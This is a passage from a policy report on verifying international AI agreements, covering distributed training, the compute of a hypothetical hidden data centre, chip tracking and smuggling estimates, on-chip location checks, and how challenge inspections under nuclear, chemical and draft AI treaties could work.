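Pretraining, the early part of training, is the hardest to divide between sites. The model learns to predict text from a vast collection. Each group of chips processes part of a batch of text and calculates how to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The groups then exchange their results and apply the same update before starting the next batch. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, this happens several times a second. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, says large-scale training normally relies on very fast connections, identical chips and a stable stock of hardware under one operator. Developers have therefore favoured single large data centres, which are easy to find.

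*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two alternatives, in which a large company could link several of its own data centres or many participants could pool their chips over the internet. An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for the usual training method. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of a model with 671 billion weights. At 60 megabits per second, exchanging one update would take about eight days, so the roughly 235,000 updates needed for training would take about 5,000 years.

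With newer methods, sites exchange information much less often. In one called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes. This cuts traffic about 500-fold with a small loss of performance, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Splitting a run between eight sites is about equivalent to losing a third of the compute. By simple extrapolation, Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single site. On the same basis, ten sites would need about 1.6 times as much.

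Developers have used these methods only for fairly small models. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion weights, on scattered machines that worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent seven minutes synchronising. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports that a model with 7 billion weights trained this way performed as well as models trained centrally with similar data and compute.

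As of December 2025, the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute behind Grok 4, a leading model from xAI. The compute used in internet runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, compared with about fivefold for the largest centralised runs, so the gap would close in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI does not expect internet projects to catch up this decade, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough chips.

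That forecast applies to small companies and volunteers, and much less to a government that owned several medium-sized sites and connected them with its own cables. Such a government would not need to persuade strangers to contribute, and ten sites would lose far less performance than 10,000.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts many problems and learns from its better answers, is easier to divide. Separate machines can produce the answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send them to a central site, which updates the weights. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way with more than 800 contributing machines or groups of machines. The machines producing answers used about four times as much compute as those doing the training. Running a finished model for users is even easier to divide because each copy can work alone.

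Training no longer has to take place in one building, but nobody has publicly shown that a model near the frontier can be trained over the internet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a sceptical view that goes further than the evidence so far supports, namely that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

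### How much could a hidden site do?

Suppose someone puts 10,000 Nvidia H100s, or similar chips, in an unreported building. The H100 is a data-centre chip that analysts also use as a unit for measuring compute. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the site needs 15 megawatts.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the whole site performs 4 × 10¹⁸. Over 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, it performs 4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of the arithmetic in a training run. That is twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about a twelfth of its estimate for Grok 4, released in 2025.

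Developers also find ways to get the same performance from less arithmetic. If this efficiency triples every year, then in one year a run of the same size will match one that would take three times as much arithmetic today, and in two years one that would take nine times as much. At that rate, the site could train a model as good as Grok 4 after about 2.3 years. The table shows how the result changes with the other assumptions.

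| Version of the example | Total FLOP | Share of Grok 4's compute | Years to match Grok 4 if efficiency triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips for 116 days | 4 × 10²⁵ | About 1/12 | 2.3 |
| The chips do half as much useful work | 2 × 10²⁵ | About 1/25 | 2.9 |
| The run lasts a full year | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | About 1/4 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 chips for 116 days | 4 × 10²⁶ | About 4/5 | 0.2 |

The number of chips matters most at the start, but efficiency gains matter more over several years because they compound. If efficiency only doubled each year, the original site would need about 3.6 years to match Grok 4. A hidden team might improve more slowly than the rest of the industry, since it would have fewer chips for experiments and might not know its competitors' methods. The power figure affects only how visible the site is, not what it can compute.

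The need to search also depends on what governments are trying to prevent. By the time the site matched Grok 4, the leading developers would probably have moved far ahead, so a government that mainly feared losing its lead might tolerate a small hidden site. But if a government feared that a model of a certain ability could help someone make a biological weapon, a delay of two or three years would not remove the danger. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a fixed level of capability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification could instead give governments time to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences.

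A site of this size would be small by industry standards. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents and cites a world total of about 20 million. The hidden site would have less than 0.4 per cent of China's compute and about 0.05 per cent of the world's. At $30,000 per chip, the price Baker and colleagues use, its chips would cost $300 million, which many governments and large companies could afford.

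### Following the chips

Investigators can look for undeclared compute without entering the suspected building. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Governments could also track chips if manufacturers and owners cooperated.

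Baker and colleagues propose tracking advanced chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Owners would report where their chips were, perhaps using hard-to-fake serial numbers, and inspectors would check random samples. Suppose a company reported 100,000 chips at a data centre but had moved 10,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors asked to see 30 chips at random, they would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, provided the company could not substitute others. The method is much less useful for chips that were never recorded, and governments would have to trace millions already in use.

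Outsiders cannot yet do this accurately. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates sales from financial reports and company disclosures. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in its chip ownership figures that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. The error was 100 times the size of the hidden site in the example. Official registers should be more accurate, because manufacturers know exactly what they ship, but even a much smaller error could conceal a site.

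American export controls provide some evidence of how well governments can track chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips there in 2024, though the true number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had received 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the central estimate, China would have enough smuggled chips for 66 sites like the one in the example.

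Epoch AI combined two estimates, one based on reported cases of chip smuggling and the other on the market for smuggled chips in China. The first depends heavily on the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch AI assumed to be between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent. Nobody has measured this share for chips, and Epoch AI based its assumption partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The share also reflects the chance of discovering that chips were smuggled, often after the event, and not the chance of finding the building where they ended up.

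Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of roughly 50,000 is five times the size of the hidden site. It does not prove that the other processors went to China, and the public records do not show where they are.

More recent evidence suggests smuggling has continued. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted chips were still reaching China through Southeast Asia and through purchases by universities.

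These figures probably exaggerate how many chips would escape an agreement that China had accepted. China has not promised to enforce American export controls, and reselling the chips inside China is legal. Under an agreement, the Chinese government could require companies to report their chips. But a government that intended to cheat would not enforce the rules against itself. It might also have domestic manufacturers, whose output would not appear in foreign sales records. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even a small share of that output could fill a 10,000-chip site.

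### Checks built into the chips

A chip could also help reveal its own location. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip was in the wrong country, but not which building it was in. If the chip stopped replying, inspectors would know only that something was wrong.

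Manufacturers could go further and make chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a licence. An undeclared site would then become useless even if nobody found it. Baker and colleagues are cautious about this because whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's chips. They suggest requiring approval from several parties.

Security is also a serious problem, because the owner has physical control of the chip and plenty of time to tamper with it. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' hardware protections. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated a highly certified Intel security device. Designers often cannot fix such faults after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Checks of this kind may become useful for future chips, but governments could not rely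 on them for most chips already in use.

### Power, images and informants

Large computers use a lot of electricity, and almost all of it turns into heat. Governments can look for unexplained demand on the grid, and satellites can record cooling equipment, construction and warm roofs. Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports and satellite images, then estimates their capacity using building permits and company disclosures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes such images as one part of a wider set of methods for monitoring an agreement.

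These methods work best on the largest sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power needs of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and cites a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 megawatts. A 15-megawatt site would not stand out much among them, and factories also use that much electricity. Wasil and colleagues accept that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

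Identifying a building as a data centre does not show what happens inside. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it. It also says that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Epoch AI was discussing the United States, where companies publish a good deal about their plans. A government determined to keep a site secret would publish less.

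If undeclared training were split across several sites, investigators could look for the traffic between them. *The Closing Window* suggests asking internet providers to watch for patterns typical of distributed training, though a skilled adversary might evade this. Governments could also require owners to report any group of chips above a set size or amount of memory. A lower threshold would make distributed training harder but would bring many more ordinary businesses and universities under inspection.

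People may be a better source than pictures, since large AI projects need many staff. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out people such as builders and maintenance staff. If 300 people knew about a hidden project and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be about 95 per cent. With 30 people, it would be about 26 per cent. The chances would not really be independent, because a government can choose loyal people and watch them all, but the example shows why team size matters. AI systems that do more of the engineering could make teams smaller.

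An agreement could encourage staff to come forward by offering rewards, anonymous channels and regular in-person meetings with inspectors. Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who revealed that the American bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. The bank paid a $415 million settlement, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. Staff on a secret government project would face much greater risks and might have no court to protect them.

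Intelligence services can look for the same evidence without the suspected government's cooperation. Baker and colleagues expect countries with weaker services to rely partly on the United States and China watching each other. An AI inspectorate that relied on tips from intelligence services would, like the IAEA, struggle to judge accusations whose sources it could not fully examine.

### Could tracking chips be enough?

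Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about a proposed agreement between the United States and China, argues that such an agreement could find undeclared compute. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and all are in the two countries or in places they strongly influence. The two governments could order manufacturers to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors and inspectors to check. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records could help trace the rest. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the proposal, estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

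This is a strong argument for making chip tracking the main method. Uranium ore is found in many countries, but a small workshop can't make an H100. A hidden project that couldn't get new chips would have to keep using its old ones while declared projects acquired better hardware.

Even if 98.5 per cent of today's 20 million H100-equivalents were accounted for, 300,000 would be missing. Together, they could perform more than twice the computation of Grok 4's training run in 116 days. This is close to the worst case, because the missing chips would probably belong to many different owners, but a government would need to gather only one in 30 of them to fill the site in the example. *Additional research for Plan A* describes its work on covert projects as a best guess with substantial uncertainty, and says many team members had different intuitions.

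Baker and colleagues also give searches of suspected sites only a supporting role. They point out that inspectors need other information to know where to look, and that a visit to one building may miss a project spread over many. They think chip tracking or whistleblower reports could work in both cases.

Tracking chips would still require inspections, because somebody has to enter declared data centres to check that the chips are there. The disagreement is therefore about entering undeclared sites. Tracking can also raise a suspicion without settling it. Suppose 10,000 chips disappear from a register, and satellite images show a new building in the same country with powerful cooling equipment. The building may hold the chips, or it may be a cryptocurrency mine, an ordinary data centre or a factory. More images would probably not show which.

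If inspectors had no right to visit, the accusing government would have to drop its accusation or act on incomplete evidence. An innocent government would also find it hard to clear itself. It could invite inspectors in, but governments may be least willing to do so when relations are bad. When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then conducting a focused investigation, and using stronger measures such as a temporary shutdown or partial penalties only if necessary. A right to visit would make that investigation much more useful.

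A site visit may not uncover smuggled chips if the inspectors are there to check something else. Epoch AI's cases of smuggled chips include a $120 million order by a Chinese appliance company. Epoch AI says the order was large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, who wanted to make sure the expensive equipment was properly installed.

An agreement that covered only runs with hundreds of thousands of chips could probably work with few visits to undeclared places, because so many chips would be hard to obtain and house without attracting notice. If the threshold were nearer 10,000 chips, sales records and images would raise more suspicions that nobody could resolve without going inside. Improvements in distributed training would have a similar effect even under a high threshold, because each site could be smaller. In both cases, an agreement would need some power to enter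 undeclared places, mainly to check specific leads rather than to search at random.

### Would one national project make this easier?

Some proposals would bring a country's most advanced AI work into a single project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) discusses such a project for the United States. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out safeguards for a government-led project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Wasil and colleagues mention an international version, in which countries would give certain advanced work to a joint institution and ban it everywhere else.

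A single project would simplify some of the inspectors' work. They would deal with one organisation instead of several competing companies, and could check one set of records. Responsibility for a violation inside the project would also be clearer. Baker and colleagues note that with private developers, it may be hard to tell whether a company acted alone or had its government's support. If the law banned all large training runs outside the project, inspectors who found one elsewhere would not have to decide whether it met detailed safety rules.

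Inspecting a national AI project would not rule out work outside it. A government could open that project to inspectors and secretly run another elsewhere, just as Iraq admitted inspectors to its declared reactors while hiding its weapons work. Cloud companies would still own large numbers of chips for serving customers, and inspectors would have to account for those too.

Centralisation might make a hidden site harder to find. Rival companies have reasons to notice when a competitor hires many engineers or buys unusual amounts of equipment, and a merger would remove some of these observers. A national project would probably also have strict security. The proposal by Harris and Harris covers personnel vetting and counterintelligence, and such measures could discourage staff from talking to foreign inspectors. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends reports when compute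 passes set levels and stronger protection for whistleblowers. Those measures would help inspectors only if the agreement let them see the reports and let staff contact them directly.

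## How would access to suspected computing sites have to differ?

An AI agreement could copy the outline of the Additional Protocol, in which states report certain activities and inspectors may visit places they have questions about. But its drafters would have to change almost every provision, mainly because computing leaves much weaker evidence than uranium does. The table gives one possible replacement for each provision.

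| Part | Additional Protocol | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| What states report | Fuel-cycle research, makers of listed equipment, exports | Makers of chips and memory, server assemblers, cloud firms, owners of large groups of chips |
| Reason to visit an unreported place | A question about the declaration, or an inconsistency in it | The same, plus planned checks of buildings that use a lot of power |
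| Notice | 24 hours | A few hours, or 24 hours with the exits watched |
| First test on arrival | Environmental samples | Counting chips, reading serial numbers, copying electricity records |
| Protection of secrets | Covers, agreed routes, screens switched off | The same, plus measurements that reveal no data |
| If the state cannot give access | Samples from nearby, or other means | Records from outside firms, or cutting the power under seal |

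### What states would report

A list of reportable manufacturers could be short. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this with the nuclear trade, where each dual-use item on the suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide.

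Reporting becomes harder once chips leave the factory, because they pass through server assemblers, distributors and cloud firms. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop companies from building AI much more capable than people (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Each state would have 120 days to register the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips.

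The protocol's yearly declarations would be too slow for tracking chips, since an owner could sell or move them several times between reports. The nuclear negotiators dropped a proposed duty to report firms that only maintain sensitive machines. AI negotiators would have good reason to include a similar duty, because someone could assemble an unregistered cluster from repaired chips. The MIRI draft treats a broken chip as a working one until officials have certified its destruction.

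The nuclear lists also became outdated. The draft defines clusters by computing power and memory to avoid this problem, so a new chip would be covered without anyone adding it to a list. The head of the agreement's technical body could lower the size limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China, the initial members of the governing council, approved it.

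### What evidence remains after a computation?

Uranium particles help inspectors because they last a long time and their isotopes can show what someone did with the uranium. At Varamin and Marivan in Iran, particles were still there about 17 years after the suspected work.

Computation leaves no physical trace comparable to the particles that nuclear material leaves at a site. A chip used for four months to train a banned model looks the same as one used for four months to forecast the weather. The fast memory next to the processor loses its contents when the power goes off. If the site's drives are encrypted, deleting the key makes their contents unreadable within seconds.

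The owner can also move the model off the site. A model with 671 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 671 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable drive or take about nine minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

The chips would take longer to remove, but they could still be gone within the protocol's normal notice period. Suppose the hidden site has 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers of eight chips each. Nvidia's own server of this type weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers would weigh about 160 tonnes in total, or eight lorry loads of 20 tonnes. If 50 pairs of workers each removed a server every half hour, they would empty the building in about 12 hours. A smaller site could be even more mobile, as Koopmanschap and Barten note that 100 H100s and their cooling equipment fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

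Electrical transformers, heavy cables and large cooling units would probably still be there when inspectors arrived. They would show how much computing the building could support, but not whether anyone had used it for computing or why.

Electricity records would be more informative. The hidden site in the earlier example would draw 15 megawatts for 116 days and use about 42 gigawatt-hours. If inspectors found a bill for that amount and knew which chips the owner had used, they could estimate that the site had performed about 4 × 10²⁵ operations at the speed assumed earlier, or about 10²⁶ at the faster speed assumed in the MIRI draft. The steady load would also be unlikely to come from an ordinary warehouse or office.

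The most useful records are those that the suspected site's owner does not control. An electricity company, a chip supplier, a bank and a haulage firm may each hold some of the evidence, and a private owner would struggle to alter all their records. A government could do so more easily, especially if it owned the electricity company.

Inspectors could use serial numbers to prove a breach without learning what the chips had computed. If they found a chip that its owner had registered at another site or reported as destroyed, the owner would have to explain the discrepancy. Activity logs could reveal more about the work, but most current chips do not keep logs suitable for inspectors, and Wasil and colleagues warn that an owner could falsify such logs.

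The closest nuclear comparison to a computing site is a workshop that makes centrifuge rotors but never handles uranium. Inspectors there have to count parts, compare shipping records and question staff. At undeclared locations, the protocol lets inspectors look around only if samples don't resolve their question. That rule would be almost useless at a computing site, where inspectors would need the right to look, count and read records on their first visit.

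Inspectors would have one advantage at computing sites, because a government that cheats needs to keep its chips. It could abandon a contaminated building and still have its enriched uranium, but if it threw away 10,000 H100s it would lose expensive equipment that might be hard to replace. Moving the chips would at least interrupt the work, so a visit might delay a violation even if inspectors found only an empty hall with 15 megawatts of cooling, which would not prove that a violation had occurred.

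### Reasons for a visit

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could enter a suspected site only with "credible information about dangerous AI activities". That standard is closer to an accusation than the protocol's, which requires a question or an inconsistency. The IAEA's experience with special inspections suggests that governments would hesitate to use such a power.

An agreement could also allow less confrontational visits, with buildings chosen by a published rule. Within a given region, inspectors might visit every building whose electricity supply had recently grown by more than 10 megawatts. A visit would not imply that the owner was suspected of anything, and in the United States a neutral rule would make it easier to obtain a warrant.

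Scher and colleagues suggest something similar when they discuss checking all aluminium smelters in case someone has secretly converted one into a data centre. But their draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites) per country per year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. If these visits counted towards the limit, inspectors would need almost seven years to visit them all. Checks based on a general rule would therefore need a separate and much larger allowance.

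Investigators might sometimes know the district but not the building. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, is a possible precedent. Wasil and colleagues note that its inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of a nuclear explosion. A similar power might help in an industrial estate with dozens of plausible buildings, though inspectors would also visit many innocent owners.

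### Securing the building before entry

The protocol normally requires the IAEA to ask for an explanation before requesting access. In a dispute under the MIRI draft, a state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to provide clarification. According to the draft's figures, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run at the prohibited level of 10²⁴ operations in 1.2 days. A hidden site could finish its run and start erasing the evidence before the clarification was due.

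The draft's council could avoid this delay by calling for an inspection immediately. The state would then have 24 hours to give access. During that time, officials from another party could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it.

This is much better suited to computing than 24 hours' notice alone, but inspectors would have to reach the site before the lorries left. The agreement would probably need to station them in each major country, with vehicles and visas ready. Satellites and drones could watch the roads in the meantime, though they could not see what a lorry was carrying.

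Monitoring a site's gates has a precedent in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors watched the exits of certain missile factories and could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers joint monitoring of the entrances to known data centres highly feasible within two years. At a previously unknown site, inspectors would have to set up the same controls in a few hours.

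Watching the gates would not stop the owner from erasing drives or sending files elsewhere. Inspectors could ask for the building's internet connection to be cut, but this could harm thousands of customers if the site belonged to an innocent cloud company. A duty to preserve evidence from the moment of notice would be more proportionate. Moving a chip or deleting a log would then itself break the agreement, and national law could impose the same duty on electricity and internet companies.

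Such a duty would work best against a private owner whose government wanted to help. A government running a secret project would probably ignore it, but might then have to explain why a building that used a lot of electricity contained only blank drives.

### What would inspectors need to establish?

On arrival, inspectors would first check whether the building contained AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect this to be obvious from inside because of the server racks and cooling equipment. Counting the chips and comparing their serial numbers with the register would take longer, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as highly feasible within a year. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) cites a precedent in the INF Treaty, whose inspectors counted missiles and examined their serial numbers.

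Inspectors could look at how the chips were connected. Training a large model normally requires much faster connections than running a finished one. Fast cables between the racks would suggest that the owner could train large models there, though an owner with enough warning could unplug the cables.

Establishing what the chips had computed would be much harder. Baker and colleagues describe several methods for known data centres. In one, the owner declares a training run and provides its code and data. Inspectors rerun part of it on a small group of computers that both sides trust, and check whether they get the same result. Power sensors help show whether the chips did any undeclared work. Other devices could intercept the data passing between chips to detect activity that did not match the declaration.

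These methods still need development, and they depend on the owner making a claim that inspectors can check, which the owner of an undeclared site has not done. Once discovered, the owner could say that the chips had been running weather forecasts and give inspectors a real forecasting program to rerun. Without reliable logs or earlier measurements, inspectors might be unable to show that the chips had done anything else.

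The agreement could avoid this problem by prohibiting unreported clusters whatever their use, as the MIRI draft does. Inspectors who found 10,000 unregistered chips would not have to prove that anyone had trained a banned model, just as the IAEA did not have to prove that South Korea's undeclared uranium was for a weapon.

The disadvantage of such a low threshold is that many innocent organisations would have to report their chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a university department or small company might be able to afford.

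*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as currently deployable, though labor-intensive. It also cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI developers, but the scheme's designers do not yet consider the highest levels feasible. At the top level, auditors would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. With current methods, inspectors could therefore show that a warehouse contained undeclared chips, but they could not reliably determine what a determined government had done with them.

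### Protecting models, customers and military work

AI companies would have stronger reasons than most manufacturers to fear a visit. An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the whole product, not just what they might remember of a centrifuge's design after seeing one. A cloud company also holds its customers' data, which it may have a legal duty to protect.

Managed access could deal with much of this because inspectors would not need to read the data. They could count chips and check serial numbers with the screens switched off. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors at monitored training sites from removing data or storage devices, and a similar rule would make sense at suspected sites. The host could also provide the cameras and measuring instruments, as long as the inspectors could test them first.

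In some cases, inspectors could clear a building without seeing its computers. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, a building whose power supply and cooling equipment can handle only 150 kilowatts cannot run more than about 100 chips. Inspectors would have to check for hidden generators and cables, but might not have to enter the computer room. This could be particularly useful at a military base, though it would not reveal unused chips in a storeroom.

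Large military and intelligence data centres would be harder cases because they might have enough power for a banned training run. The MIRI draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive declared sites, but a suspected site would have no sensors in place. The owner might let inspectors choose a sample of racks to examine, with everything covered except the chips' serial numbers. If the owner kept every rack covered, the inspectors could not answer their question.

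Governments would also worry that inspectors were spies. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes an IAEA historian who writes that states have always feared industrial espionage by inspectors. It also reports that, as precautions in arms control inspections, host countries checked inspectors' equipment on arrival, escorts accompanied the inspectors throughout, and soft covers hid the shape of missile warheads. Some agreements prohibited cameras from transmitting live pictures abroad.

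These precautions address the fear that an inspector will steal a model well, but they address the fear of sabotage less well, because knowing the location of a building's power supply could help someone plan an attack. Iran has a similar concern about its uranium. The MIRI draft increases the fear of attack by allowing military action against AI hardware as a last resort, so a government could reasonably worry that inspectors' reports would be used to choose targets.

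The draft also weakens its own confidentiality protections. Inspectors must pass on only relevant information, but the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates. The IAEA's system is safer in this respect because its staff owe their duties to the agency. An AI inspectorate would need similar independence for companies to trust it with commercial secrets.

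### What do published proposals provide?

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight detailed proposals for AI agreements, of which seven provide for on-site inspectors and six for challenge inspections. But their paper presents challenge inspections as a way to stop misuse at monitored facilities. For finding hidden facilities, it lists only surveillance, power monitoring, intelligence and information from people. It also leaves out legal and sovereignty problems, which might prevent a visit even when inspectors know where to go.

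Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. National regulators would start by collecting reports on how large data centres use their chips. One possible check is to send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, where a late answer might mean the chip was busy with undeclared work. The agency would later run trial audits and inspections. Under a companion agreement, only countries with approved regulation could import the most advanced chips.

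This proposal mainly targets known companies with very large data centres. It would make hidden sites harder to supply, and a register of chips could reveal that some were missing. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if developers could train advanced models with less compute or spread the work between sites. Searches would matter most under those same conditions.

Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors check serial numbers, activity logs, training records, total computing power and signs of tampering. They mention short-notice challenge inspections as one option, and suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out a banned training run without showing them exactly what the chips are doing.

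Unlike these proposals, the MIRI draft specifies who could order a visit to a suspected site and how soon it would happen. It takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which any member can request an inspection of "any facility or location" in another member's territory. The table compares the draft and the convention with the protocol's rules for undeclared places.

| | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
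|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | The IAEA | Any member state | Any party, or the council itself |
| Who can block a visit | Nobody, but a state "unable" to give access may offer alternatives | Three-quarters of the Executive Council, within 12 hours | Either the United States or China |
| Maximum wait for access | No fixed limit, but at least 24 hours' notice | About five days | 24 hours |
| Control of exits before entry | None | Checks on vehicles, but not on people or their private cars | Checks on people and vehicles |
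| Yearly limit | None | None | 20 in each country |

Under the MIRI draft, the council acts by consensus and its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness, because the draft is particularly meant to assure each of these countries that the other is not cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, because a request goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote.

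The convention's other rules would suit computing less well. Five days would be more than enough to empty a data centre. The convention also exempts people leaving the site from inspection, which makes sense when inspectors are looking for tonnes of chemicals, but a person could leave with a model on a small drive.

### Why has nobody used the chemical power?

No member state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. A government that requests one publicly accuses another of cheating, and may have to reveal intelligence to support the accusation. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused appears to have been cleared, even if it removed the evidence the day before.

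The power may have had some effect without being used. A government considering a secret weapons plant has to assume that inspectors could arrive, and members may answer questions more readily because a formal request could follow. But nobody can measure this effect, and it probably weakens as governments come to expect that inspectors won't request access.

The IAEA has carried out well over a hundred complementary access visits in a single year, under a weaker right than challenge inspection. It probably uses this right so often in large part because its staff can ask to see a building as part of their ordinary work, without a government making a public accusation. An AI agreement would therefore do better to give its inspectorate a modest power that it could use regularly, and keep challenge inspections for serious cases. If inspectors visited dozens of warehouses every year, one more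 request would attract little attention.

### If a court or government refuses

The constitutional objection to nuclear visits would also apply to AI, since companies own most of the chips. American law shows that a government can meet this objection by obtaining warrants for foreign inspectors to enter private property. Checks at the exits would be harder to defend, because courts are likely to protect a person carrying a laptop more than a factory floor, and the MIRI draft would let foreign officials do the checking. National police could instead carry out the searches under a warrant while inspectors watched, though officials might struggle to obtain the warrant within a few hours.

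If a court refused access, the government could offer alternatives, as the protocol allows. It might provide electricity records, sales records from chip suppliers or interviews with the builders. It could also offer to disconnect the building's power and let inspectors seal the supply, an option with no close nuclear equivalent. The chips could not compute without power, and the owner would not have to show anyone the data. Inspectors would still need to watch for generators and for anyone removing the chips. Cutting the power would stop further work, but it would not reveal what the owner had already done.

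The most serious objection is that powerful countries will refuse. The United States and China own a large share of the world's compute and would be the hardest to punish. Existing treaties give this objection some support. The nuclear-weapon states chose which parts of the protocol to accept, and the American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the President deny an inspection that may threaten national security.

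Supporters can reply that rivals have accepted intrusive inspections when they wanted the same right in return. Scher and colleagues point to hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Its successor, New START, allowed 18 a year. But those inspectors mostly visited places the two sides had listed, so the record is weaker evidence that great powers would allow searches for unknown sites than that they would open known ones.

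A great power that feared a rival's secret project might still accept a few visits to suspected sites on its own territory, but it would probably insist on a quota and on strong protection for military secrets. If other countries had to accept more visits, the agreement would have the inequality that Brazil objects to in the nuclear system.

The agreement would also have to specify how to treat a refusal of access. Baker and colleagues suggest that other governments could presume a violation, or that the agreement could define refusal as a breach of procedure. The second option is safer because a government may have an innocent reason to keep inspectors out. It would still allow a response, such as stopping chip exports or requiring the site to stay switched off until the dispute was settled.

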